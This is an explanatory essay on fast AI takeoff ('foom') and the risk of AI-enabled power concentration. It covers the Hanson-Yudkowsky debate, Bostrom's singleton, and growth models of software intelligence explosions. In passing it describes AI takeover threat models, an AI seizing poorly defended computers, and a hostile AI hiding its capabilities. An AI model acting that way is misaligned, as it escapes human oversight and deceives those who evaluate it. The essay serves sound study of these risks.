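# Foom and the fear that a small group could use superintelligence to take control

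## What is foom, and what would god-like power mean?

Foom is an informal name for the hypothesis that an AI system able to do AI research would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days, weeks or a few months. In the classic version, this happens inside a single project before anyone else can catch up. The word imitates the sound of something expanding all at once. "Fast takeoff" and "hard takeoff" are more sober terms for the same thing. Nothing like this has happened so far. People worry about it for several reasons, one of them political. If a company, a government or a handful of people owned the system that took off, they might gain power that nobody else could check.

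### The basic terms

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. A system that beats all humans at mathematics or at breaking into computers but does badly elsewhere is not superintelligent. AI may well become superhuman in such narrow fields long before it does so in general, as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

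Recursive self-improvement means that an AI improves its successor, which then improves its own successor. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI risk writer most associated with the word "foom", explained why this might matter by comparing it to investing in bonds. An investor who spends the interest receives the same sum every year, so the total received grows linearly (y = mt). An investor who uses the interest to buy more bonds earns in proportion to the current holding (dy/dt = my), so the holding grows exponentially (y = e^(mt)). Human researchers' brains stay the same as the AI they build gets better, but once AI does the research, each improvement to the AI also improves the researcher.

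If this loop runs fast enough, the result is an intelligence explosion, which Chan and colleagues define as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They describe something more like a growing research staff than a single program rewriting itself. AI systems do more and more of an AI company's work, that work yields better AI systems, and the effective staff becomes larger, faster and more able. The advances can come from hardware (more and better chips) or software (better algorithms, data and code). A software intelligence explosion would run on software advances alone, with a fixed stock of chips. It gets most of the attention because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

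"Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, however long that takes.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Whose goals those are is a separate question. An AI system that carried out a dictator's orders would count as aligned in this sense. The harm it did would be misuse, which is harm done by people directing an AI system that does what they want. In an AI takeover, by contrast, AI systems seize control for their own ends, against the wishes of every human.

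### From Good to Bostrom

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, made an early version of this argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He supposed that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and a "baby Newton" for a small percentage more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good wrote that there would then be an "explosive" development in science, which a note defines as far faster than any science had moved before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

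In the same essay, Good thought there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because multiple machines might come into conflict. He suggested, half joking, that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines could meet at a summit conference and decide to merge.

Three years later, Good put the idea in its now familiar form. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that humans need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition included in the passage quoted by Scientific American's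 *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* Good favored building such a machine, and the abstract of his paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

Good gave no timetable for the explosion itself, but Yudkowsky gave a rough one. He argued that when a chain of improvements feeds back into itself, it should either stop, because each gain fails to produce the next, or "go FOOM". For progress to continue at a pace that humans could comfortably follow, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, and he thought that unlikely. In another 2008 text, which Luuk quotes in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Yudkowsky put the time from the critical point to superintelligence at "weeks or less". He also expected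 the explosion to happen in one place. The economist Robin Hanson disputed this at length in a debate that the two later published as a book.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this material into a vocabulary in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, summarises the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence 6* (2014). Bostrom starts from a small equation:

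rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given effort. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress if the difficulty stays the same, but the rate doesn't change if the difficulty also doubles. The equation is true by definition, so we can't use it to make predictions without estimating how the two quantities will change.

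Bostrom's account depends on a point he calls the crossover, beyond which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Grace gives an example of an ordinary company that is far from this point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working time on searches. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is far too weak for anyone to notice. After the crossover, the loop would dominate, because the system would supply most of the effort to improve itself and would supply more as it got smarter.

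Bostrom distinguishes three speeds of takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but didn't rule out a slow one. Many people now use the labels differently. They call a takeoff of a few months fast, and one that takes several years and changes the whole economy along the way slow. Two people who both expect a "slow takeoff" may therefore have in mind durations that differ by a century.

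### Three grades of power

"God-like power" has no technical meaning, but power itself can be usefully defined. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) adapts a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, in which power is an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. We can then ask whom the actor prevails over, and for how long. Writers on superintelligence make at least three claims that differ greatly in strength, and they do not always distinguish between them.

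The weakest claim is that AI lets a small group achieve local dominance, meaning control of one industry or one state. A company might make itself indispensable to an economy and dictate terms to its government. A head of government might use AI to escape oversight by the courts and the legislature. The extreme case is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes a state with the help of AI that obeys it. Monopolies and dictatorships have existed before, so only the means would be new. Stead and Hobbs note that rulers have always needed a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and that loyal AI systems could make such people less necessary.

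A stronger claim is that AI lets one actor dominate every rival, including other states. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage. His definition, which *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes from the 2014 book, requires advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", so an actor could hold such an advantage and decline to use it. The investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner asserts in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies. These claims are weaker than Bostrom's, because a country can have robust military superiority over its rivals and still be unable to govern them. Chan and colleagues are more cautious still. They write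 that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, but they call the impacts uncertain.

The strongest claim is that the control would last and nobody could reverse it. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) calls a world order a singleton if it has "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. His examples include a world dictatorship, but also a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine, and he sees real advantages in a good singleton, which could end arms races. But he also writes that a single state, an elite group or an individual with a decisive technological lead might form one, and that once formed, it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop every internal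 challenge.

He explains that a singleton has no neighbours, so people would lose the usual ways to escape or correct a bad government. When an ordinary state goes bad, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can outcompete or invade it, and reformers can use better-run societies as a model.

Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration of power as a small group gaining enough power to severely disempower most people, in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. They also list what has weakened powerful people's control in the past: leaders die, values change, rival countries grow stronger, and rulers need workers and soldiers who can refuse. Control would be irreversible only if AI disabled most or all of these checks.

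The scope of a group's power and its duration can vary separately. A regime could last forever inside one country, or dominate the world and collapse after a decade. People who speak of god-like power usually mean power that is both worldwide and permanent. Of the writers here, Bostrom comes closest to asserting that this could happen, and he presents it as a possibility that follows from other possibilities.

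### One word, two stories

Foom describes a speed. It leaves open who benefits, and two quite different fears have grown up around it.

In the older and more familiar version, the AI acts for itself. Its makers fail to give it the goals they intended, it becomes far more capable than they are, and it takes control. Its owners lose everything, as does everyone else. Good's proviso about docility points to this danger, which has been Yudkowsky's main concern and much of Bostrom's.

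The other fear is that the AI obeys its owners and they use it to take control. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse list "human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence" as a challenge alongside AI takeover. They argue against the common assumption that the outcome depends only on alignment, with humanity permanently disempowered if alignment fails and able to leave its remaining problems to AI if it succeeds. Chan and colleagues likewise treat the loss of human control over AI and the erosion of checks on human power as separate risks of an intelligence explosion.

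The AI takeover and human takeover scenarios share most of their early steps, but differ in whether the AI obeys its owners. An AI takeover becomes possible when alignment fails, while a human takeover requires alignment to work at least well enough for the owners' purposes. A technical advance that lowers one risk can therefore leave the other unchanged or even raise it.

### The five links

The story in which the AI acts for its owners has five links, and it needs all of them.

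1. AI takes over AI research. Systems come to do most or all of the work of building their successors, where earlier ones only helped human staff.
2. Progress accelerates sharply. The loop between better AI and faster research overcomes whatever slows it down, and years of advances arrive in months.
3. One actor pulls far ahead. The gains stay with one company or one state long enough for competitors to fall hopelessly behind.
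4. Capability becomes power over people and things. The leader turns better thinking into money, weapons, influence, or control over machines and institutions.
5. The AI obeys a small group. It follows the wishes of a few people, and neither the system itself nor anyone else involved in running it stands in their way.

Luuk breaks the fast-takeoff scenario into a similar chain, but with the AI system as the main actor. A superintelligent system exists, it has or quickly acquires the knowledge it needs, it quickly uses that knowledge to gain control, and catastrophic misuse follows. Luuk observes that disagreements about fast takeoff depend on which link a person finds implausible. The same is true of the five links above. Someone who doubts that progress will accelerate and someone who expects competitors to keep up may both reject the scenario for different reasons.

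The assumptions needed at each step of the argument depend on the degree of power in question. A group that wants to capture one government needs to overcome that country's police, courts and army, and a modest lead over other AI developers might be enough. A decisive strategic advantage requires a lead over every other state, including those with nuclear weapons. Irreversible control requires that the lead never close and that the AI never stop obeying, even after its original owners have died or fallen out with each other.

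The weaker grades of power may not require foom. Stead and Hobbs count an intelligence explosion as one of several ways a few actors could gain sole access to the best AI. A company or country could also build a lead gradually, or someone could suddenly take over existing systems by hacking them or seizing them through law or force.

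## Why did Yudkowsky expect one project to outrun the world, and Hanson not?

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias from June to December 2008, mainly about whether one actor would pull far ahead of everyone else. Both thought machine intelligence would be extremely important, and both expected an economy that included it to grow very quickly by present standards. Yudkowsky expected a single AI system to improve itself until it could out-think all of humanity. Hanson expected the AIs, their owners and the economy around them to speed up together, with no part able to do so alone. For anyone worried about a small group taking control, where the growth happens matters as much as its speed, because a few people could own a single runaway system but not a whole economy.

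### Yudkowsky's self-rewriting system

Yudkowsky's argument in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) begins with the optimization process, his term for anything that can find a rare good design among a huge number of bad ones. Car parts put together at random would almost never make something that drives, yet engineers produce cars all the time. Yudkowsky counts natural selection and human intelligence as the two great optimization processes in Earth's history. The products of both have become more complex at an accelerating rate, while the processes have hardly changed. Evolution produced cats, for example, but cats did not change how evolution works. Similarly, people developed science using brains with the same basic parts as those of the first farmers.

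Occasionally a small change did improve the process itself. Sexual recombination improved the way evolution searches, and writing and science improved the way people think. Yudkowsky argues that these rare changes mark the epochs of history because everything afterwards went faster. An AI system that understood its own code and could rewrite all of it would make such changes constantly. A weak system would fail at this, just as a chimpanzee would fail to redesign its own brain. But once a system could make itself better at making improvements, he saw no reason for its growth to follow past trends.

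One objection is that each further improvement might take exponentially more work. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection had exerted roughly constant pressure on the ancestors of humans, and that equal steps in intelligence don't seem to have each taken exponentially longer than the last. He also relied heavily on the difference between chimpanzees and people. Human brains are about four times as large, but he thought most of the difference lay in the algorithms, and that a fairly small change in design had therefore produced a species that took over the planet.

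If so, perhaps only a few deep insights separated the AI of 2008 from something superhuman. Yudkowsky put the number at about ten in one place and at one or two in another. He also thought the hardware could be cheap, and roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. The phrase "brain in a box in a basement", which came up often in the later live debate, comes from this idea.

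Fast progress would not keep one project ahead if everyone could copy it, so Yudkowsky needed a reason for the gains to stay local. AI projects in 2008 had such different designs that he could hardly imagine them trading what they had learned. He argued that even two AIs with the same design would in effect think in different languages if each formed its own concept of an apple and built further ideas on it. Changes to source code would be just as hard to share, because a system can modify its own code much more easily than it can sell the modification to a system with different code. Each system would therefore keep the compounding gains from its own improvements. Yudkowsky added that an AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs.

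### Hanson's leaky economy

Hanson started by imagining a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Groups of tools sometimes improve each other in a burst, but such bursts usually end quickly. By Hanson's count, at most three in human history had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

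Hanson then pointed out that Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying this. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team devoted to doing so. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext, video conferencing and email. This was about as good a head start as anyone could hope for, but the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped them much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as the few key ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

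Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far a winner gets ahead of its competitors. The gap tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial choices, if earlier wins help a competitor win again, or if the first to arrive can easily grab and defend a valuable resource. It tends to be small if competitors learn about each other's work, share standards or need each other's products. He noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry spread with much less inequality between winners and losers. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He used recursivity and the advantage gained from earlier wins to explain why human brains took over and Engelbart didn't.

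Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Hanson put more weight on accumulated content (knowledge, habits and techniques) than on clever design. He argued that if a group of people had better-designed brains but were isolated in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because of everything it had built up. A new AI would face the same handicap, he thought, unless it could absorb or trade for what others knew. Yudkowsky replied that other animals had a head start of millions of years on humans, and that humans overtook them because human minds were better designed.

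Hanson objected to the method as well. He called Yudkowsky's account "meta-level determinism" and tried to test it against history. It seemed to imply that the appearance of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but Hanson judged the three increases to be similar in size. He also found it implausible that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. He preferred economic ideas whose predictions had already succeeded. Yudkowsky thought this was a mistake when the thing doing the inventing was about to change.

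They debated the question live in 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world. Hanson reports in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. He counted this as a win, though both had lost votes, and remarked that contrarians usually win such debates.

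### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky's next contribution was a long technical paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), which recast the dispute as a question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment. A mind can use some of its thinking to produce larger, faster or better-designed minds, which can then do more thinking. The question is how much additional ability a given amount of thinking produces, and whether that gain shrinks after the easy improvements have been made.

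Put this way, the old analogies are evidence about the shape of a curve. For human evolution, the input is accumulated selection pressure and the output is mental ability. The paper discusses complications in separate sections. A step that was hard for evolution may be easy for an engineer, or the reverse. Also, only creatures that evolved intelligence can study the question, so their own history may make intelligence look easier to reach than it is.

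In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Yudkowsky questions whether Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would hold if minds ran a million times as fast as a human's. Such minds could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so he asks whether they would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. Dividing a year and a half by a million gives about 47 seconds, but Alexander points out that other inputs would limit the pace long before it got that fast. The example therefore shows that the old trend would break, but not how fast the new one would be.

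Yudkowsky expected better minds to matter more than faster or larger ones, and faster or larger minds to matter more than additional ones. He expected better algorithms to bring the highest returns. But high returns alone don't favour one project, because they could just as well produce Hanson's general acceleration if improvements spread easily. The paper therefore treats whether an explosion would be local or distributed as a separate question, and it ends by calling the whole subject an open problem.

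### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson with a 2018 essay called *Takeoff Speeds*. He proposed a test that could in principle be checked against economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. So even in a slow takeoff, world output would grow faster than it ever has. Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), compares this smooth but fast growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

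Christiano argued that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a thing before they can build the thing itself, and that the worse version is usually still quite useful. So before AI can transform the world, there should be AI that can nearly do so, and companies will already be selling it. He applied the same argument to recursive self-improvement. AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and will already have sped up research. He accepted that growth would eventually run away, but argued that AI would already have changed the world by then, and that any newcomer would have to compete with strong systems belonging to other people.

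Alexander expects that if takeoff is slow, there will be warning, governments will get involved, and the result will depend mostly on ordinary political and economic competition, with a few large states and companies having more influence than others. If takeoff is fast, he thinks whoever has the first AI to take off will have complete control over the process.

Yudkowsky replied in a series of exchanges in 2021, arguing in part that economic output is a poor measure of how capable AI has become. Regulators can delay a technology for years after it works, so AI could be able to drive cars well before the end of the world without many people being allowed to buy a self-driving car. An AI with hostile aims might also pretend to be less capable than it was. Progress in the laboratory could therefore be perfectly smooth while economic output stayed on trend almost until the end.

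He also denied that underlying progress had to be smooth. The Wright brothers didn't need four times the wingspan of the last failed plane to build the first one that could fly. No slightly worse atomic bomb had destroyed a tenth of a city a year earlier. He again cited the jump from chimpanzees to humans. Christiano answered that evolution hadn't selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a simple change could suddenly unlock a lot of unused ability. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, he argued, so they wouldn't overlook such an easy gain for long. Yudkowsky partly granted this, but maintained that humans had become able to do nuclear physics with brains that evolution had shaped for chipping flint and outwitting each other. He took this to mean that some designs generalise very widely all at once, and that AI researchers might come across one.

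Alexander came to think that the chimpanzee comparison should count for little. That seems right, because it is a single case, and evolution was selecting for something other than what AI developers aim for. It can show that a jump is possible, but it is weak evidence of how likely AI developers are to meet one. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. World output has not yet doubled within four years, let alone within one, so his test remains undecided.

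### How the old predictions turned out

Other claims from the debate are easier to check because AI has changed so much since 2008. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn searched the collected text of the debate for predictions on which there was already strong evidence, then asked whose follower would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
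|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer emulations of scanned human brains? | Yes | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky, but only weakly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one project help the others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
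| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge humans have accumulated? | Not much | Very much | Too unclear to call |
| Does progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Leans to Hanson |

1a3orn thought Hanson had done a little better overall, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

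Computing power is the most important item on the list. Researchers usually date the success of modern neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, to a 2012 image-recognition system called AlexNet. It used mostly familiar methods, but its makers ran it on graphics chips, which let them train a far larger network. A commenter on the article calculated that better algorithms improved efficiency 44-fold between 2012 and 2020, while the computing power used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold. This makes it harder to believe that a human-level mind could run on a 1996 desktop.

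One critic rejected the verdict, arguing that the bottleneck had been the time researchers needed to think of experiments and interpret the results. On this view, a team in 2008 that received the key papers of the following decade would have made rapid progress with the computers it had, while a team that received modern chips but no papers would have needed many years. Others expected algorithms to matter more from then on, which would again favour Yudkowsky's position.

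People also disagree about who was right about sharing. 1a3orn pointed out that most developers had settled on one type of neural network, the transformer, and that people routinely adapt a network trained for one purpose to another. Critics replied that companies mostly train each new language model from scratch, and that merging two models by averaging their internal numbers works only if the two began their training together. Both descriptions are accurate. Directly combining two separately trained models is still awkward, as Yudkowsky expected, but methods and designs have passed between companies quite freely, as Hanson expected. The movement of methods probably matters more to whether one project can leave the others behind, at least while human researchers are doing the copying.

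The evidence on how much AI needs human knowledge points both ways. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his view that a lack of accumulated human skill would do little to hold AI back. Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. But large language models, which are far more general, have learned from a significant fraction of everything humans have written.

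Yudkowsky has also claimed credit for expecting simple designs to generalise widely, as language models do. 1a3orn searched the text for this prediction and found no clear statement of it. But one commenter argued that Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc showed he had expected AI to need a lot of custom engineering for different skills, and 1a3orn agreed that this could easily count as another point for Yudkowsky. A later reviewer was harsher, suggesting that if people still argue about how a prediction turned out after the event, it may never have been much of a prediction.

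One commenter judged Yudkowsky closer on very general AI and how soon it would come, and Hanson closer on computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their products to the world. That seems fairer than naming one winner. General learning methods won, but through enormous spending on chips, and several companies reached similar results at about the same time. A small, secret team is therefore a less plausible candidate for taking over the world than it seemed in 2008. A large company or a government is more plausible, though either would have rivals with similar resources and would find it harder to go unnoticed.

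All of these results come from a period in which humans did nearly all the research. Yudkowsky's central claim concerned what would happen after a system could redesign itself, so Hanson's good record on the years before that point doesn't settle the dispute in his favor. Some people also defend a version of the basement story. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), expects a new kind of AI to replace language models, and thinks it might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get it from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence. The takeoff would then be extremely sharp and local even without recursive self-improvement. Byrnes acknowledges that his belief is unusual and that language models have developed very differently. If the next kind of AI behaves as he expects, the costs and close competition of the past decade will be a poor guide to it.

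## Could AI that improves AI accelerate without new hardware?

Economists have since taken up Yudkowsky's question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, building models and trying to measure the most important number. Much of this work concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the chips it already has.

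Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers a single company could run. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs lasting up to eight hours, which they treat as a researcher's working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens a day is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. An error of a factor of ten in either direction would put the number between 2 million and 200 million. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need about as much computing power to run as current systems do.

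A workforce of that size would probably speed up research as soon as it arrived. But progress would keep accelerating only if the workforce grew fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding further improvements.

### The growth model

Most of the models adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth. For AI research, it takes this form:

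g = c·L^λ·A^(−β)

A is the level of software, g is its growth rate, L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work of a given quality.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate a given research staff can achieve.

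While humans do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more researchers just to keep improving at the same rate. Full automation would change this, because better software would itself enlarge the workforce. If A doubled, a fixed stock of chips could run twice as many AI researchers, so L would be proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives

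g = k·A^(λ−β)

where k is another constant. Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the additional researchers more than make up for the greater difficulty, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If β is larger, each doubling takes longer.

Researchers usually express this comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. If r is 1, the two effects cancel out and software keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls over time, although software keeps improving.

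The step from A to L is exact only if better software means cheaper AI. Many improvements make AI systems more capable instead, and nobody knows how many extra researchers would match a given gain in ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that the usual model implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, says that such a model really describes a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

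### A worked example

Because λ − β equals β(r − 1), we can rewrite the model as an equation for how the growth rate changes over time. Its solution is

g(t) = g0 / (1 − β(r−1)·g0·t)

where g0 is the growth rate at the moment of full automation and t is the number of years since then.

The following numbers are illustrative and are not a forecast. Suppose software starts out improving sixfold a year, which makes g0 the natural logarithm of 6, or about 1.79, and suppose β is 0.4. After about two and a half years, three values of r give these results:

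| r | Pace compared with the start | Total improvement in software |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 times as fast | about 100,000-fold |
| 1 | the same | about 90-fold |
| 0.7 | about 65% as fast | about 36-fold |

With r at 1.5, β(r−1) is 0.2, and the denominator shrinks from 1 to 0.1 in about 2.5 years. It reaches zero a little over three months later, when the formula gives infinite growth, so something would have to stop the process before then. With r at 0.7, software still becomes 36 times better even though research is slowing down, so progress can be very fast by ordinary standards for a while even as it fades.

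The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and r, β and g0 together determine how soon. Halving g0 would double the time to reach a tenfold pace. Doubling β to 0.8 while keeping r at 1.5 would halve the original time, even though a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. This is because r is λ divided by β, so keeping r the same while β doubles requires λ to double too, and the extra researchers then contribute much more.

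Software can't improve forever, so r must eventually fall below 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the research group Forethought assumed that efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) after full automation. The accelerating case above uses five of those orders of magnitude to reach a tenfold pace. If the limit were near the bottom of the range, most of the room for improvement would be gone by then.

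### Estimates of r

Researchers measure r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did this for the research group Epoch AI in three fields, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) reports central estimates between about 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate was 1.89 for language models, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error, was wider still, from 0.38 to 2.71.

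Ho and Whitfill think the data are poor. A count of papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, modern language models use a technique called residual connections, which owes much to computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field and had to assume that it stayed constant.

They therefore tried a second method, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort, total effort grew slightly faster than efficiency, which puts r just under 1. This method is also incomplete, because it omits the outside research that OpenAI's staff drew on.

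Computer chess has better records of software progress. Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates includes an r of 0.83 for chess, with a range from 0.53 to 1.12, from work by Ege Erdil and colleagues. We may learn little about language models from chess programs, but a lower estimate from a field with better data somewhat weakens the case for an explosion.

Chan and colleagues discuss several errors that could make the estimates too high or too low. Software and computing power grew together in the past, so some gains credited to software may have depended on larger training runs. The transformer, for instance, has a large advantage over older designs at large scale but a fairly small one at small scale. With a fixed stock of chips, r might therefore be lower than the historical estimates. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better ways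 for a model to use tools, and including these could raise r.

Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly software progress would accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates held after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared. Averaged across the three fields, those estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The first doubling of software would take 4.5 months, and each later one would take about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

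This is a year sooner than in the worked example, even though r is lower, at about 1.39. The starting speeds are almost the same, and the difference comes from λ − β, which is 0.39 here and 0.2 in the example.

The 17-month figure deserves less confidence than the claim that r is above 1. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. But if researchers duplicate each other's work, λ should be at most 1. Ho and Whitfill call a value like 1.40 unrealistic and hope that the ratio r is more reliable than the separate exponents. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same would lengthen the 17 months to about two years.

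Tadepalli's newer estimate, from October 2026, measures software progress mainly by the cost of running AI systems. This is a closer match to the model's input, because running costs determine how many AI researchers fit on a fixed stock of chips. His central estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for the inputs, and 49% produced an explosion. He warns against reading this as a probability. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been improving, and published figures for that rate differ by a factor of ten. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

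Together, these estimates make it plausible that r is above 1, but they don't establish it. They also assume that research needs only a large supply of AI labour.

### Experiments and computing power

An AI researcher with a promising idea still has to test it, which requires chips. If careful thought can replace many of these experiments, a larger automated workforce will keep speeding up research. But if each idea needs a large experiment, millions of AI researchers could be waiting for the same chips.

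Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. They looked at how much computing power companies used per employee as chips became cheaper relative to wages, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. From these they estimated the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however much labour is available.

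In Whitfill and Wu's basic model, the elasticity was 2.58, so an explosion looked possible. They then assumed that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest models of the day, and so get more expensive as those models grow. Under that assumption the elasticity was about zero, so extra thinking without extra experiments would achieve nothing. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible because, if it were true, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

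Neither result is strong. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for how OpenAI divided its spending between research and training in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of computing differently, though the margin of error for the lower figure includes 1.

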